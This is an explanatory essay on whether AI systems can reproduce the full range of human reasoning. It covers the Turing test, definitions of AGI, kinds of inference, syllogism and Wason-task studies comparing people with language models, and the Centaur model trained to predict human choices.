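# Can artificial systems reproduce the full range of human reasoning, and how would that target be specified?

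## What "reproducing full human reasoning" could mean

People have been trying to make machines reason like humans for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. In 2026 these machines are mostly language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. People disagree about whether such systems have already matched human reasoning, soon will, or never can. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different targets.

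Two claims from 2026 appear to contradict each other. In February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that it does. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, their reasons are that current models converse adequately, solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level and handle doctoral-level problems in several fields, and that we ask no more than that of any individual person. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presented computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans and works through non-human mechanisms.

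Both claims can be true, because Chen and colleagues are describing what the systems achieve, while Mitchell is describing how they work. Chen and colleagues also say outright that intelligence need not follow the human model. The real disagreement is narrower and concerns which tests count. In *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mitchell granted that AI systems beat people on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) but argued that they still struggle "in unhumanlike ways" on real tasks that need the same abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise accuses those who announce human-level machines of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Evidence can bear on this disagreement once the two sides name their tests.

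### How the aim took shape

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too loose to answer, because defining "think" by common usage would turn the matter into an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The messages are typed so that only intellectual abilities count, not looks or voice. Turing considered it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He set the objection aside because it would not matter for a machine that played the game well.

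This early version of the aim was fairly exact and concerned only outward performance. Its pass mark was Turing's suggestion, quoted in *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022), that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Johnson reports that in a test from March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The argument has continued anyway, which suggests that most participants want more than a convincing conversation.

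*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It started from the conjecture that someone could, in principle, describe each aspect of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport points out that the proposal ends with a looser aim, to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This aim requires only the right behaviour, however the builders get it. Language models have done far more for the looser aim than for the conjecture, since nobody programmed them with a description of reasoning. Turing had allowed for a machine that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates.

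Two people later coined the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) independently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, suggested the term as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown when the system was built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it does not mention humans.

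The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has kept changing. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how many people now conflate generality with superhuman skill, although a system can have either without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore dates AGI to those first models, while others in Musser's article deny that even the newest ones qualify. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

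### Three kinds of inference

Reasoning is, roughly, drawing conclusions from what one already knows or supposes, though researchers define it in competing ways. Most lists of the types of reasoning include the same three kinds of inference.

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. If every number 9 bus stops at the hospital, and this is a number 9 bus, then it stops at the hospital. Induction generalises from cases. If the bus has been late on each of the last thirty Mondays, it will probably be late next Monday. More cases make the conclusion more likely but never certain. Abduction looks for the best explanation. If the stop is empty at rush hour and there are cones across the road, the route has probably been diverted. As Burnell and colleagues note, abduction involves forming a new hypothesis, whereas induction only extends a pattern already in the observations.

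People rarely use only one kind of reasoning at a time. Burnell and colleagues describe fluid reasoning, the ability to find patterns and apply them to unfamiliar problems, as a mix of all three.

### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network is, in effect, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run huge amounts of text through it and have it predict each next word (or piece of a word) from the words before. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Musser explains that predicting well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To continue a detective story plausibly on its last page, for instance, it helps to have kept track of who was in the house.

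Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure rates the outcome. The procedure can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, run tests on a computer program, or use a model of people's preferences to judge the response. Training makes highly scored attempts more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to show the model which steps to take.

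Much of this training now goes into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next, so the steps serve as scratch paper. They may not faithfully reflect the computation that produces the answer.

Users and testers usually interact with a model through a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, but they admit the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard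 harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. A reported score for Astra is therefore ambiguous unless the harness is named.

### The specified claim

Each word in "reproduce full human reasoning" needs to be defined. "Full" could mean everything any person has ever reasoned out, or only the range that one ordinary person covers. Chen and colleagues prefer something like the second reading, because no human being would meet the first. "Human" could mean a typical adult, a trained logician or the best specialist in each field. "Reasoning" could include or exclude the instant recognition of a familiar pattern. "Reproduce" could mean getting equally good results by any method (human-level) or working the way people do, including making their characteristic mistakes (human-like).

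A specified claim makes these decisions explicit by filling in five blanks: which kinds of reasoning, whose, what must match, on which tests and conditions, and at what pass mark. Syllogisms make a convenient small example. A syllogism has two premises that share a term, and the task is to find what follows about the other two terms. Each premise takes one of four forms (all, some, no, some are not) and the terms can stand in four different orders, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 types. Of these, 27 yield a conclusion. For the other 37 the right answer is "nothing follows". Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, drew on an online experiment in which 139 people answered every type once. With that experiment as the standard, the blanks could read:

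| Blank | One way to fill it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of reasoning | Deduction from two premises |
| Whose | The 139 participants |
| What must match | The share of correct answers |
| Tests and conditions | All 64 types, nine answer options, a short practice beforehand |
| Pass mark | At least the participants' average |

This claim is modest, and anyone with the data can check it. Whether a system meets it depends heavily on how each blank is filled. The participants' accuracy averaged roughly 50%, so the pass mark is low. The language models that Eisape and colleagues tested in 2023 are long out of date, but their results show why the choice of types matters. The two largest models beat people on the 27 types with a conclusion but scored close to zero on the 37 where nothing follows, partly because of how the researchers prompted them. A claim limited to the 27 types would have missed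 that failure.

Replacing "the share of correct answers" with "the pattern of errors" in the table's claim changes which machines would satisfy it. People make systematic errors. Told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, they overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion, provided there are any bakers, is that some chemists are not artists, and participants gave that answer 3% of the time. A machine that always answered correctly would easily satisfy the original claim but fail the one about errors.

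Recent models come close to being that machine. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and had them judge whether the stated conclusion followed. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 50% for people, because a yes-or-no judgement is much easier than a choice among nine options, and the study tested no people. Poddar and colleagues also looked for belief bias, the human tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. An example is the argument that all things with an engine need oil, cars need oil, and therefore cars have engines. The four most accurate models showed almost no belief bias. Their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between items where logic agreed with plausibility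 and items where it did not.

The much larger gaps among the weaker models, up to 47 points, are harder to interpret. Half the items used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of these items with the unbelievable ones. On their counts, a program that rejected every argument without reading it would show a "belief bias" of about 52 points, and the model with the 47-point gap did reject most of the valid arguments. This problem hardly affects the results for the top models, because their near-perfect accuracy leaves little room for any bias. They answer correctly at least as often as people and do not share the human belief bias.

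### Can, has and will

Even with all five blanks filled, someone may claim that a machine *can* meet the target in principle, that an existing system *has* met it, or that present methods *will* meet it, and each claim needs different evidence.

The question of principle covers any imaginable machine, and Turing said explicitly that he was not asking about the computers of his day. Rapaport defends a cautious yes, on the grounds that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why human thought should not be computable, meaning that some program could carry it out with enough time and memory. He is clear that this doesn't mean anyone will build such a program. All possible games of noughts and crosses fit on one sheet of paper, but listing all possible chess games would take more space and time than the universe has. Perfect chess is therefore computable but out of reach, and chess programs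 win by methods that are merely good enough. Rapaport suspects that full human-level thought is at least as complex. The comparison is limited because people already reason at human level every day, while nobody has ever played perfect chess.

Whether AI has reproduced full human reasoning has to be judged for a particular system under stated conditions. It is easy to credit one system with the work of several. AGI Society gives an example from September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proposed proof, and that it then used Astra to formalise and check the proof. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what AI could do by then, but weaker evidence that Astra alone had reached any given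 level.

A forecast that present methods will reproduce full human reasoning could be wrong even if reproducing it is possible in principle. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, complains that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet in order to learn. If he is right, that counts against today's way of building models but not against other approaches. The first page of the Dartmouth proposal contains both a conjecture about what is possible in principle and an estimate that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. If the group had made no such advance that summer, the estimate would have been wrong, but the conjecture could still have been true.

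## Deciding which kinds of reasoning are included

A specified claim must first state which kinds of reasoning it covers, and researchers have not agreed on which to include. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reviewed influential papers on language models and found that they use the word "reasoning" without a clear meaning. A 2023 survey by Huang and Chang, for instance, defines reasoning as thinking logically and systematically. It then divides reasoning into a formal kind that follows rules and an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense, but the informal kind is hard to reconcile with "systematically".

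Højer thinks that in practice "reasoning" has come to mean a format in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) fits this description: T, A = M(x, C), where a model M takes a prompt x and context C and produces intermediate text T and an answer A. Read literally, this definition would count a model as reasoning if it padded a guess with irrelevant steps, but would exclude a person who solved the problem silently.

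Højer prefers to call what language models do "inference" because their output isn't guaranteed to be logically consistent. A model's next word depends only on the preceding text, and training rewards the model for matching the statistics of its data. But the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason not to call the process "reasoning", since people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either.

### Three definitions

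Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and they say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count. "Valid" can't have its strict logical sense here, since they include induction and abduction, which can lead from true observations to a false conclusion. Excluding pattern matching also fits poorly with their framework's aim of describing what a system can accomplish while staying neutral about how, because the exclusion depends on how the system produced its answer. Two systems could give identical answers on a logic test while only one of them was reasoning by this definition, and we couldn't tell which from their scores.

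*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a second definition, in which reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in an answer. The paper draws on the philosopher John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to bring in others to discover whether the two agree.

In the formal version, a system starts from an input x and moves through states s₁, s₂ and so on. It chooses each step based on the state it has just reached and stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal, so the number of steps depends on the case. A procedure that always runs through the same five steps does not qualify, however complicated they are. This is also why written-out steps matter so much for language models. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it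 produces, so it can work longer on a hard problem by writing more words.

Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from two other ways of getting an answer right: memorisation and what they call comprehension, meaning learned association. One benchmark question requires memorisation because it asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a person who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work it out. Another asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and a reader can pick the option "populated areas" largely by association. Their example of a question that does need reasoning describes a study in which a special programme for young children improved their later schooling, and concludes that a similar programme would help all children. To find the flaw, the reader has to try out several possible objections.

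By this definition, the same question can require reasoning from one system but not from another. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason through a fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only something like muscle memory. A list of topics is therefore not enough to fill the first blank, because the claim must also account for what the system has seen before.

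The third definition is much broader and covers any thinking that leads to a belief or a decision. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird comes close to it in *Deductive Reasoning* (1999), where he describes reasoning as a process that yields a conclusion from perceptions, thoughts or assertions. The reasoner may be almost unconscious of this process, but it must be systematic, which rules out daydreaming. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) explicitly adds decisions, and it also counts intuitive judgements and "embodied" reasoning, such as predicting how objects will move and acting on the prediction.

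A mechanic working on a faulty car recognises a worn bearing by its sound, traces an electrical fault by testing one circuit after another, adds up the bill, and decides that the car isn't worth repairing. All of this is reasoning in the broad sense. The search definition includes tracing the fault, but it excludes recognising the bearing and probably adding up the bill, which takes the same steps every time. Burnell and colleagues would include adding up the bill, because they list arithmetic as mathematical reasoning, but probably not recognising the bearing.

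None of these definitions is simply correct, but the claim that AI has matched human reasoning is much larger under the third than under the first, because the third includes physical skills that a text-only system cannot attempt.

### What people do when they reason

It would help to know how people reason, and psychologists have several theories. One of the oldest is that the mind contains formal rules, like those of logic, that apply to a statement's form regardless of its content. Lance Rips implemented a version of this theory in a computer program called PSYCOP. The main rival is Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, in which people imagine the situations that would make the premises true and check what else is true in them.

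An inference that Johnson-Laird uses shows the difference. If a test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough. It isn't rotating fast enough. Therefore the test is not to continue. (He believes that a failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster.) Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. In Rips's theory the reasoner has no single rule for it and has to put together a small proof:

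1. If the test is to continue, the turbine is rotating fast enough. (Premise)
2. The turbine is not rotating fast enough. (Premise)
3. Suppose that the test is to continue.
4. Then the turbine is rotating fast enough. (From 1 and 3)
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is false and the test is not to continue.

Line 4 follows from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A".

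In the theory of mental models, the reasoner thinks about possibilities instead. The first premise allows three of them:

- The test continues and the turbine is fast enough.
- The test stops and the turbine is fast enough.
- The test stops and the turbine is too slow.

The second premise eliminates the first two. In the only one left the test stops, so that conclusion must be true.

Both theories explain why people find this inference harder than modus ponens. Rips argues that it takes more steps, while Johnson-Laird argues that it requires people to consider more possibilities, and that they tend to save effort by keeping only the first one clearly in mind. That possibility is enough for modus ponens but doesn't help with this inference.

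*Why Machines Don't (yet) Reason Like People* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2019) gives a better example for telling the theories apart. It has two premises: "If she plays a musical instrument, then she doesn't play a harp" and "She plays a harp." By the same pattern as before, it follows that she doesn't play a musical instrument, which is absurd. Adding the premise that harps are instruments doesn't help, because in standard logic an extra premise can never cancel a conclusion. People who know what a harp is see that the second statement conflicts with every possibility the first allows, so they reject one of the two. Someone who favours mental rules can answer that people notice the contradiction and stop, but then an important part of their reasoning depends on something besides the rules.

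A third group of psychologists, led by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, holds that everyday reasoning is probabilistic. On this view, "if A then B" expresses a high probability of B given A, and people are seldom certain of their premises. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the turbine will be fast enough if the test continues, and 80% confident that the test will continue. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* gives the general formula for the probability of the conclusion. If the first probability is x and the second is y, the probability that the turbine will be fast enough lies between xy and 1 − y + xy, or between 72% and 92% here. The result is a range because the premises give no information about the turbine's speed in the 20% of cases where the test stops.

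Khemlani and Johnson-Laird object that probability theory accepts many of the same pointless inferences as logic, such as going from "A" to "A or B", which people rarely draw. They add that it does not explain why some inferences are harder than others. They are defending their own theory, but it is fair to raise this second objection against any account of how people think.

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Some logical reasoning may be fast. Handley and colleagues found that when the logic of a simple modus ponens argument conflicted with its plausibility, the conflict interfered more with people's judgements of plausibility than with their judgements of logic. This suggests that people had seen the logical answer quickly and without effort. *When fast logic meets slow belief* set out to replicate and extend the experiment. If some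 deduction does happen this way, a definition of reasoning that excludes everything automatic would leave out some good human deduction.

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves, to persuade others, and to judge the reasons others give them. If they are right, a set of puzzles that one person solves alone misses much of what reasoning is for.

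Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, think that such theories conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. For example, probability theories describe what a good reasoner should conclude, and dual-process theories describe when people make an effort. But mental rules and mental models are rival accounts of how people get from premises to a conclusion, and which account is right affects how the first blank should be filled. If people use formal rules, a test could measure their reasoning with abstract letters and ignore what they know about turbines and harps. If they use models of situations, understanding the subject is part of reasoning, and a test with letters measures only part of it.

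### Two inventories

Listing the abilities a claim covers avoids having to choose between these theories. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which direct behaviour towards goals. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Under "reasoning" they list only deduction, induction, abduction, analogy and mathematical reasoning, and much of what most people would call reasoning comes under other headings.

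Li and colleagues list 28 elements of reasoning in four groups. Four are properties that any valid reasoning must have, such as logical coherence. Five are controls for choosing and monitoring an approach. Seven are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time, and twelve are operations, such as breaking a problem into parts. The matches in the table are approximate.

| Ability | Heading in Burnell and colleagues | Nearest elements in Li and colleagues |
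|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Reasoning | Logical coherence; forward chaining (working from known facts towards a goal) |
| Induction | Reasoning | Abstraction |
| Abduction | Reasoning | None; causal organisation is closest |
| Analogy | Reasoning | Context alignment (fitting the approach to the problem); pattern recognition |
| Mathematics | Reasoning for calculation, problem solving for the rest | None of its own |
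| Causal, spatial and temporal reasoning | Problem solving | Causal, spatial and temporal organisation |
| Fluid reasoning | Problem solving | Spread over several |
| Planning | Executive functions | Goal management; strategy selection; backward chaining (working back from the goal) |
| Reasoning about other minds | Social cognition | Context awareness, in part |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | Metacognition | Self-awareness; evaluation; verification |
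| Recognising patterns | Not reasoning if automatic | Pattern recognition |

A system could therefore match people on everything Burnell and colleagues call reasoning and still be poor at working out causes, planning or guessing what someone else believes. They would not call such a system generally intelligent, because they require all ten faculties. But a headline saying it had "matched human reasoning" would be accurate by their definition and would mislead most readers. It is safer to name the specific abilities than to refer only to "reasoning".

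The last row contains a direct disagreement. Li and colleagues count pattern recognition as part of reasoning because experts depend on it, for example to see at once what sort of problem they face.

The two lists also have different purposes. "Causal problem solving" names a type of task, so a tester can set such tasks and count the correct answers. "Backward chaining" names part of the process of reaching an answer. Using the 28 elements in a claim therefore partly fills in the third blank, because the claim then requires some similarity in how people and machines think. Other lists mix the two kinds of item. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts social and temporal reasoning alongside the techniques of using external tools and writing out steps (chain-of-thought), so a claim about "all the types" on that list would be hard to interpret.

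### What the traces of people and models contain

Li and colleagues also used their elements to compare people with models. They wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise and had people recruited online think aloud while solving them, which produced 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen language models wrote out their reasoning on the same problems. Another model, GPT-4.1, then marked where each of the 28 elements appeared.

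The models' traces contained every element that people used. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces than in people's. Self-awareness and context awareness were more common in people.

In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both attributed the slow replies to a mismatch in communication styles. The participant explained that quick replies made them feel reassured and considered whether the friendship met their emotional needs. The model used more than twice as many words and analysed the situation as an outside observer.

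People and models differed more when their answers were wrong. People's logical coherence score was 77% higher in correct transcripts than in incorrect ones, while the models' traces were almost equally coherent either way. People who answered incorrectly also talked more about their own limits, sometimes saying they weren't good at this kind of problem. The models devoted a 71% smaller share of the trace to checking individual steps when the answer was wrong.

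As problems became more open-ended, people considered their goals and what they did and didn't know slightly more, while the models did so less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check themselves by training on problems with verifiable answers, and so do it less on problems without them.

These findings need some caution because people thinking aloud skip well-practised steps, so their transcripts understate what they do, and a model's written steps may not reflect its actual computation. The fifteen models were also fairly small open ones, far behind the best systems of late 2026. The study is better evidence that a model can have an ability and fail to use it at the right moment than it is of how large that gap is today.

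A further experiment supports that distinction. Li and colleagues identified the sequence of elements that went with success on each type of problem and turned it into written instructions. They then gave each model the instructions with problems it had already attempted, half of which it had got right the first time. The five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, including 18.8 on dilemmas, whereas the five least accurate lost 3.6 points over all problem types. Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use unless told to. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers that the grader used for problems without a checkable solution, so part of the gain may have come from the instructions moving the models' answers closer to Claude's way of answering. Even so, anyone who claims that a system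 has a reasoning ability should specify whether the ability includes choosing a suitable approach or whether the tester may supply one.

Researchers don't study all these elements equally. In a pool of 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models, 54% made verification a deliberate part of their design, but only 13% did so for self-awareness and 12% for causal organisation. Li and colleagues caution that this pool is not a representative sample. A list of abilities taken from existing research will probably have the same gaps.

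### Why a closed list may not be enough

A machine that matched people on every kind of reasoning they use today might still lack their ability to develop new kinds. Aristotle worked out a theory of formal proof in the fourth century BCE. Nobody could calculate systematically with probabilities until Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat took up the problem in 1654. The proof about the turbine uses natural deduction, a method the logician Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s. A machine that had mastered every kind of reasoning known in 1600, but could never go beyond them, would not have had the full range of human reasoning even in 1600.

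Johnson-Laird thinks any theory of human deduction has to explain both how people were able to invent logic and why they make mistakes. He concludes that untrained people have a modest deductive ability, enough to build logic on but not enough to prevent errors.

Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and say that nobody could list every type of problem that people can solve. It includes "knowledge discovery", the ability to come up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions in science, but not quite the ability to develop new ways of reasoning. Language models have already produced major new results, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but a new theorem doesn't have to involve a new way of reasoning, since mathematicians have been proving theorems for more than two thousand years.

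Inventions like these may only recombine abilities that people already had. Probability theory, for instance, uses counting, ratios and deduction. Li and colleagues include productivity, the capacity to form unlimited new thoughts from a limited stock of parts, among their elements. If new methods only recombine existing abilities, a closed list of basic elements could be complete even though the list of methods is not. But a machine could have all the elements and never combine them in a useful new way, and the experiment with written instructions gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

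The best reply is to test whether a system can learn unfamiliar methods of reasoning. A tester could invent a set of rules for drawing conclusions, found in no existing textbook, and explain them with a few worked examples. The system and a group of people would then use the rules to attempt new problems, and the tester would record how many correct answers each gave and how much teaching each needed. This doesn't require a complete list of methods, because the test measures whether the system can learn one more. The method must be new to the system, or the test will measure what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. Suitable tests are scarce, and Burnell and colleagues count learning among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

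Learning a method from a teacher is easier than inventing one. Whether the target should include invention depends on whose reasoning the claim is about. Most people learn to use proofs or probabilities at school and never invent anything comparable, so a claim about an ordinary adult can reasonably leave out invention. A claim about everything humanity has achieved by reasoning has to include it.

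The claim should also include how long the learning has to last. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given, while a person who has understood a new method can usually still apply it the following week.

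## Deciding whether answers, errors or processes must match

A claim that a machine reproduces human reasoning also has to state what the machine and people must share. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) call human-level and human-like reasoning logically independent. A machine could match human performance by very different means, or be organised like a human mind and perform far worse.

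"Human-like" can also mean several things. The neuroscientist David Marr thought any information-processing system could be described at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register in *Vision* (1982). At the computational level, the register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and what steps it follows. One register might add in decimal, as children learn to, and another in binary. The implementation level is the physical machinery, such as gears or transistors. Two registers that always print the same total can still differ at both lower levels.

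### Four cards

A puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s shows why it matters whether answers, errors or processes must match. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and the task is to turn over only the cards that could show whether the rule is true.

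Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the cards to turn are the E, which might have an odd number behind it, and the 7, which might have a vowel. The K doesn't matter, and neither does the 4, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Roughly one person in ten gets this right, and most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4.

People do much better with some familiar rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", with cards for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because rules about which transport someone takes to which city have helped in some experiments but not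 others. Psychologists still argue about whether people are using a general grasp of permission, a knack for catching cheats, or something else.

The puzzle gives at least four different targets for a machine:

| What must match | The target on this puzzle | A machine that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Choose the right cards at least as often as people do | A program that checks what could be on the back of each card |
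| Errors | Fail on letters, succeed on beer, and make the same wrong choices as people in the same proportions | A random picker that uses the percentages from the experiments |
| Procedure | Reach those choices by the steps people take | A working version of the correct psychological theory |
| Physical system | Carry out those steps as a brain does | Something built very much like a brain |

The rows for answers and errors both belong to Marr's computational level because they concern only which response goes with which problem. The answers row uses logic as its standard, while the errors row uses people's actual behaviour.

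The random picker seems like a cheat, and a new version of the puzzle would expose it. Suppose the rule becomes "If a card has a vowel on one side, it does *not* have an even number on the other". The correct cards are now the E and the 4, and most people choose them. The psychologist Jonathan Evans explained that people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions, which happen to be correct in this version, so their success doesn't mean they have become better at logic. Errors can therefore be good evidence about procedure if the tester changes the problem so that rival procedures give different answers.

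A machine that always chooses correctly meets the first target and does better than nine people in ten. A program can do this in a few lines of code by checking everything that might be on the back of each card and turning the card if any possibility breaks the rule. If the target is a typical adult's reasoning, the program is better described as replacing that reasoning than reproducing it. But a trained logician might check the same possibilities, in which case the program would have reproduced that person's reasoning on this one puzzle.

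The usual choice may also not be a mistake. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the cards as a sample from which to learn whether the rule holds in general. If vowels and even numbers are both fairly rare, as most properties are in everyday life, the E and the 4 are the most informative cards to turn. On this view, people answer a slightly different question well, and the machine in the first row is solving the wrong problem.

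*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) identifies a more general difficulty. Psychologists separate how people ought to reason from how they do reason, but AI researchers who want machines to reason like people use actual human reasoning as the standard. Taken literally, this standard would make it a defect for a machine to solve Wason's puzzle more often than people do. That suits a psychologist who wants a model of the mind, but few people want it in a machine that does their accounts.

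### Whether language models share the errors

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested several models on simple inferences, syllogisms and versions of Wason's puzzle in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). A content effect is a change in performance caused by a problem's subject matter rather than its logical form. Like people, the models did better on Wason's puzzle when the rule was realistic and were more willing to accept a syllogism when its conclusion was believable, although nobody had trained them to imitate these tendencies.

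Those models came before reasoning models, and the effect has since shrunk in at least one of the tasks. The four most accurate models that Poddar and colleagues tested on syllogisms in 2025 showed almost no belief bias. This may be partly because developers first pretrain models to continue human text, then train them to give correct answers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Marcel Binz and colleagues that this later training makes models behave less like people, across model families, sizes and training objectives.

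*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* found that people and models respond differently to strategic cues and have different biases. High accuracy on syllogisms therefore doesn't mean that a model's errors on harder problems will be ones that people would make or expect.

Wason's original cards are now a poor test of whether models match human reasoning, because many textbooks and web pages explain the answer. A useful test would use new rules, some plausible, some implausible and some nonsensical, and would include the version with "not". It would also need to be hard enough that even the best models make some errors, so that those errors can be compared with people's.

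### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to match human behaviour, errors included. The researchers converted the results of 160 psychology experiments into plain-text transcripts, each giving the instructions and then what one participant saw and chose on each trial. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' responses counted in training, so the model was not trained to write instructions.

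Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model.

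This kind of prediction is easier than behaving like a person, because the model sees the participant's real earlier choices. Musslick (2025) warns that a model can predict each next response well and still produce implausible behaviour when it generates a whole sequence by itself. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate its own sequences in three tasks. In one, where players choose repeatedly between two options that pay out points, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. In another, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real players do. In the third, players predicted the choices of others in economic games. Like the human participants, Centaur did well when the other players were human (64% correct) and badly when they were artificial (35%).

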